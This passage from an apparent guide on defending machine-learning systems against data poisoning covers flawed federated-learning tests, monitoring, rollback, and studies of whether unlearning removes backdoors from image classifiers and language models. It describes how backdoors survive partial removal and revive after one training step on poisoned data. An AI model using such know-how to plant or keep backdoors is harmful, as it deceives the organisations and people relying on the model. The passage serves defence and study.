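| Using a dataset that is naturally hard to poison | About 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | Include harder tasks and other types of data |
| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% | Divide the data as unevenly as in real use |
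| Using a slow training method, which gives attackers more time | About 40% | Use a current, faster method |
| Ignoring large systems and their practical limits | Only 24% tested the cross-device setting | Test at the intended scale and count the costs |
| Using simplistic attacks | About 40% | Use strong attacks designed for the defence |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | Only 4% reported results for individual clients | Report results by client and by class |

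These errors can make a weak defence look strong. When a fifth of the clients were malicious and the server used a trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. In a test on images of clothing, accuracy under one attack was 80% when clients had fairly similar data and 59% when their data differed more. A stronger attack lowered the 59% to 51%.

The researchers also trained a model on a version of CIFAR-10 that had ten times as many images in one class as in each of the others. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27%.

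An organisation doesn't have to avoid all six errors in its own tests. For example, a group of four hospitals has no reason to simulate a million phones, but it does need to test against strong attacks, include realistic differences between sites, and report results separately for each hospital.

### What to monitor

After each retraining, the team can compare the new data and model with the last snapshot. Useful measures include:

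- the number of records and labels from each source
- the share of each source's records that the detector flags
- accuracy on the trusted test set for each group of patients or customers
- cases where the new model and a much older one disagree
- new accounts and changes in access

The team should set limits for these measures in advance and decide who can stop a release. Otherwise, it may dismiss a warning because the new model is already late. For the 1,000-record clinics above, the team could investigate whenever the detector flags more than 70 records.

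The planted-poison test is worth repeating whenever the organisation adds a data source, changes the type of model or switches supplier, since any of these can make old results irrelevant.

### Rolling back and finding the source

If the team suspects poisoning, it should first stop retraining, save the logs and the suspicious data, and switch to a fallback it trusts, such as an older model, a simple set of rules or a manual process. A bank that returns to a six-month-old model will miss some new kinds of fraud, so it may need extra analysts for a while.

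Next, the team has to find the source of the poison. Suppose it has kept a year of weekly models and knows a case that the current model gets wrong because of the poison. It can test that case on the model from the middle of the year, then search the earlier models if that one also fails, or the later models if it doesn't. Halving the range this way finds the first bad model among 52 in at most six tests, as long as every model after it also gets the case wrong. The team can then check the logs to see who added or changed data before that model was trained.

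The team should retrain without everything that came from the compromised account or source, including records that look clean, because poisoned records it fails to spot can keep the attack working. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in image classifiers by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. They then retrained without a tenth of the poisoned images, as if a defender had found only those, and the backdoors still worked 76% to almost 100% of the time. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that retraining did not remove the harm even when the defender had identified and removed 80% of the manipulated data.

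Once the organisation has a clean model, it can rerun past cases and list those where the answer changes. A hospital can then contact the affected clinicians and patients, starting with those for whom a wrong answer would be most dangerous. A lender can reconsider loans it refused. Rerunning cases is possible only if the organisation recorded the inputs and the model version behind each decision. The organisation should also warn the supplier, any partners that use the same data, and regulators where the law requires it.

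A rehearsal can be as simple as picking an old snapshot at random once a year, rebuilding the model, checking that it gives the same answers as before, and timing the process. This can reveal a missing file or obsolete software while there is still time to fix it.

### Whether machine unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining, usually by adjusting the finished model.

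Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and a small language model. Each method had the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poisoning, and results varied between images and text. Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against untargeted poisoning. In one test, it raised an image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against targeted poisoning. Some other methods lowered the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing.

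The researchers suggest two reasons. Poison moves the model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so a short correction may not be enough. It also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back. Experiments on simple models supported both explanations.

Later results are more mixed. In *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), where all the poisoned images were again identified, most methods neutralised a backdoor triggered by a small patch. Five methods failed, including one that produced a model that put almost every image in the same class. Results against false labels were less consistent, and several methods restored accuracy on the affected classes without removing the effect of the poisoned records. A visible patch is probably easier to unlearn than the subtle targeted poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues used.

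*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used unlearning on models that summarise text. Adjusting a model to do worse on about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the quality of other summaries. The method needs little enough time and computing power to try while a full retraining is under way.

A defender rarely identifies all the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when less than 80% of it has been identified. But *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found one method that removed a patch backdoor when only 10% was known. The method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) nearly eliminated backdoors without any of the original training data. It uses a small set of examples with the same type of corruption to estimate which parameter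 change to reverse, so the defender must already have a good idea of what the attacker did.

A backdoor that has stopped working may still be in the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited one layer of their classifiers and reduced the triggers' success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. They then trained the edited models for one step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, and the success rate returned to between 76% and 100%. The same step left the success rate on a clean model at 1% to 2%. An organisation that keeps retraining on data the attacker can still reach could therefore accidentally restore the backdoor.

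No test of a model's answers can show that it has forgotten something, because two models can give identical answers while one still holds the information in an unused part. Testing the answers is still necessary because they affect patients and customers. But a team that relies on unlearning should also compare the model's internal layers with those of models retrained without the poison. This requires specialists and much of the computing that unlearning was meant to save.

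### Recovering a federated model

A federated group may have to remove a malicious client's influence after many rounds of training. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the harmful direction from the client's last few updates, subtracts it from the model, and continues training with the honest clients. In the paper's main test, 6 of 20 clients were malicious. The method reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5% in 124 seconds, while retraining reduced it to 0.3% in 406 seconds.

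This is promising, but the server must already know which clients are malicious, have their individual updates, and hold a small clean dataset. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server unless the clients later reveal them. The tests also mainly covered the model's answers, so they can't rule out a hidden backdoor.

An older method, FedRecover, estimates the updates that honest clients would have sent without the attack. When Khan and colleagues tested it, accuracy on MNIST recovered from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed 19 percentage points below the original. In one comparison using the same number of real client updates, retraining from scratch gave about 80% accuracy and FedRecover about 76%. FedRecover also needed around 200 GB to store past updates for a small MNIST model. For a few hospitals or banks, retraining without the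 bad client is probably simpler and more reliable.

### Models that make deletion easy

Some models allow exact deletion of a record, which gives the same result as retraining without it. In the example with six warfarin patients, k is the sum of weight × dose divided by the sum of weight². With all six records, k is 11,270 / 35,500 = 0.317. The corrupted record F contributes 1,000 to the first sum and 10,000 to the second. Subtracting these gives 10,270 / 25,500 = 0.403, the same k as training on the other five records.

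Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended this approach to models that also choose their own settings and label some of their training data. All 2,400 deletions they tested gave the same result as full retraining, apart from rounding. The method needs a fixed way of turning each image into numbers, and with their hand-designed one the model was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. Using a large pretrained network instead raised accuracy to 98%, but deletion would not remove the effects of any poison in that network's training data.

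Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data also reduces the retraining needed to recover from poisoning. If a hospital has 50 models and finds ten poisoned images, it has to retrain at most ten models. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a method that divides the data this way was 4 to 14 times faster than full retraining.
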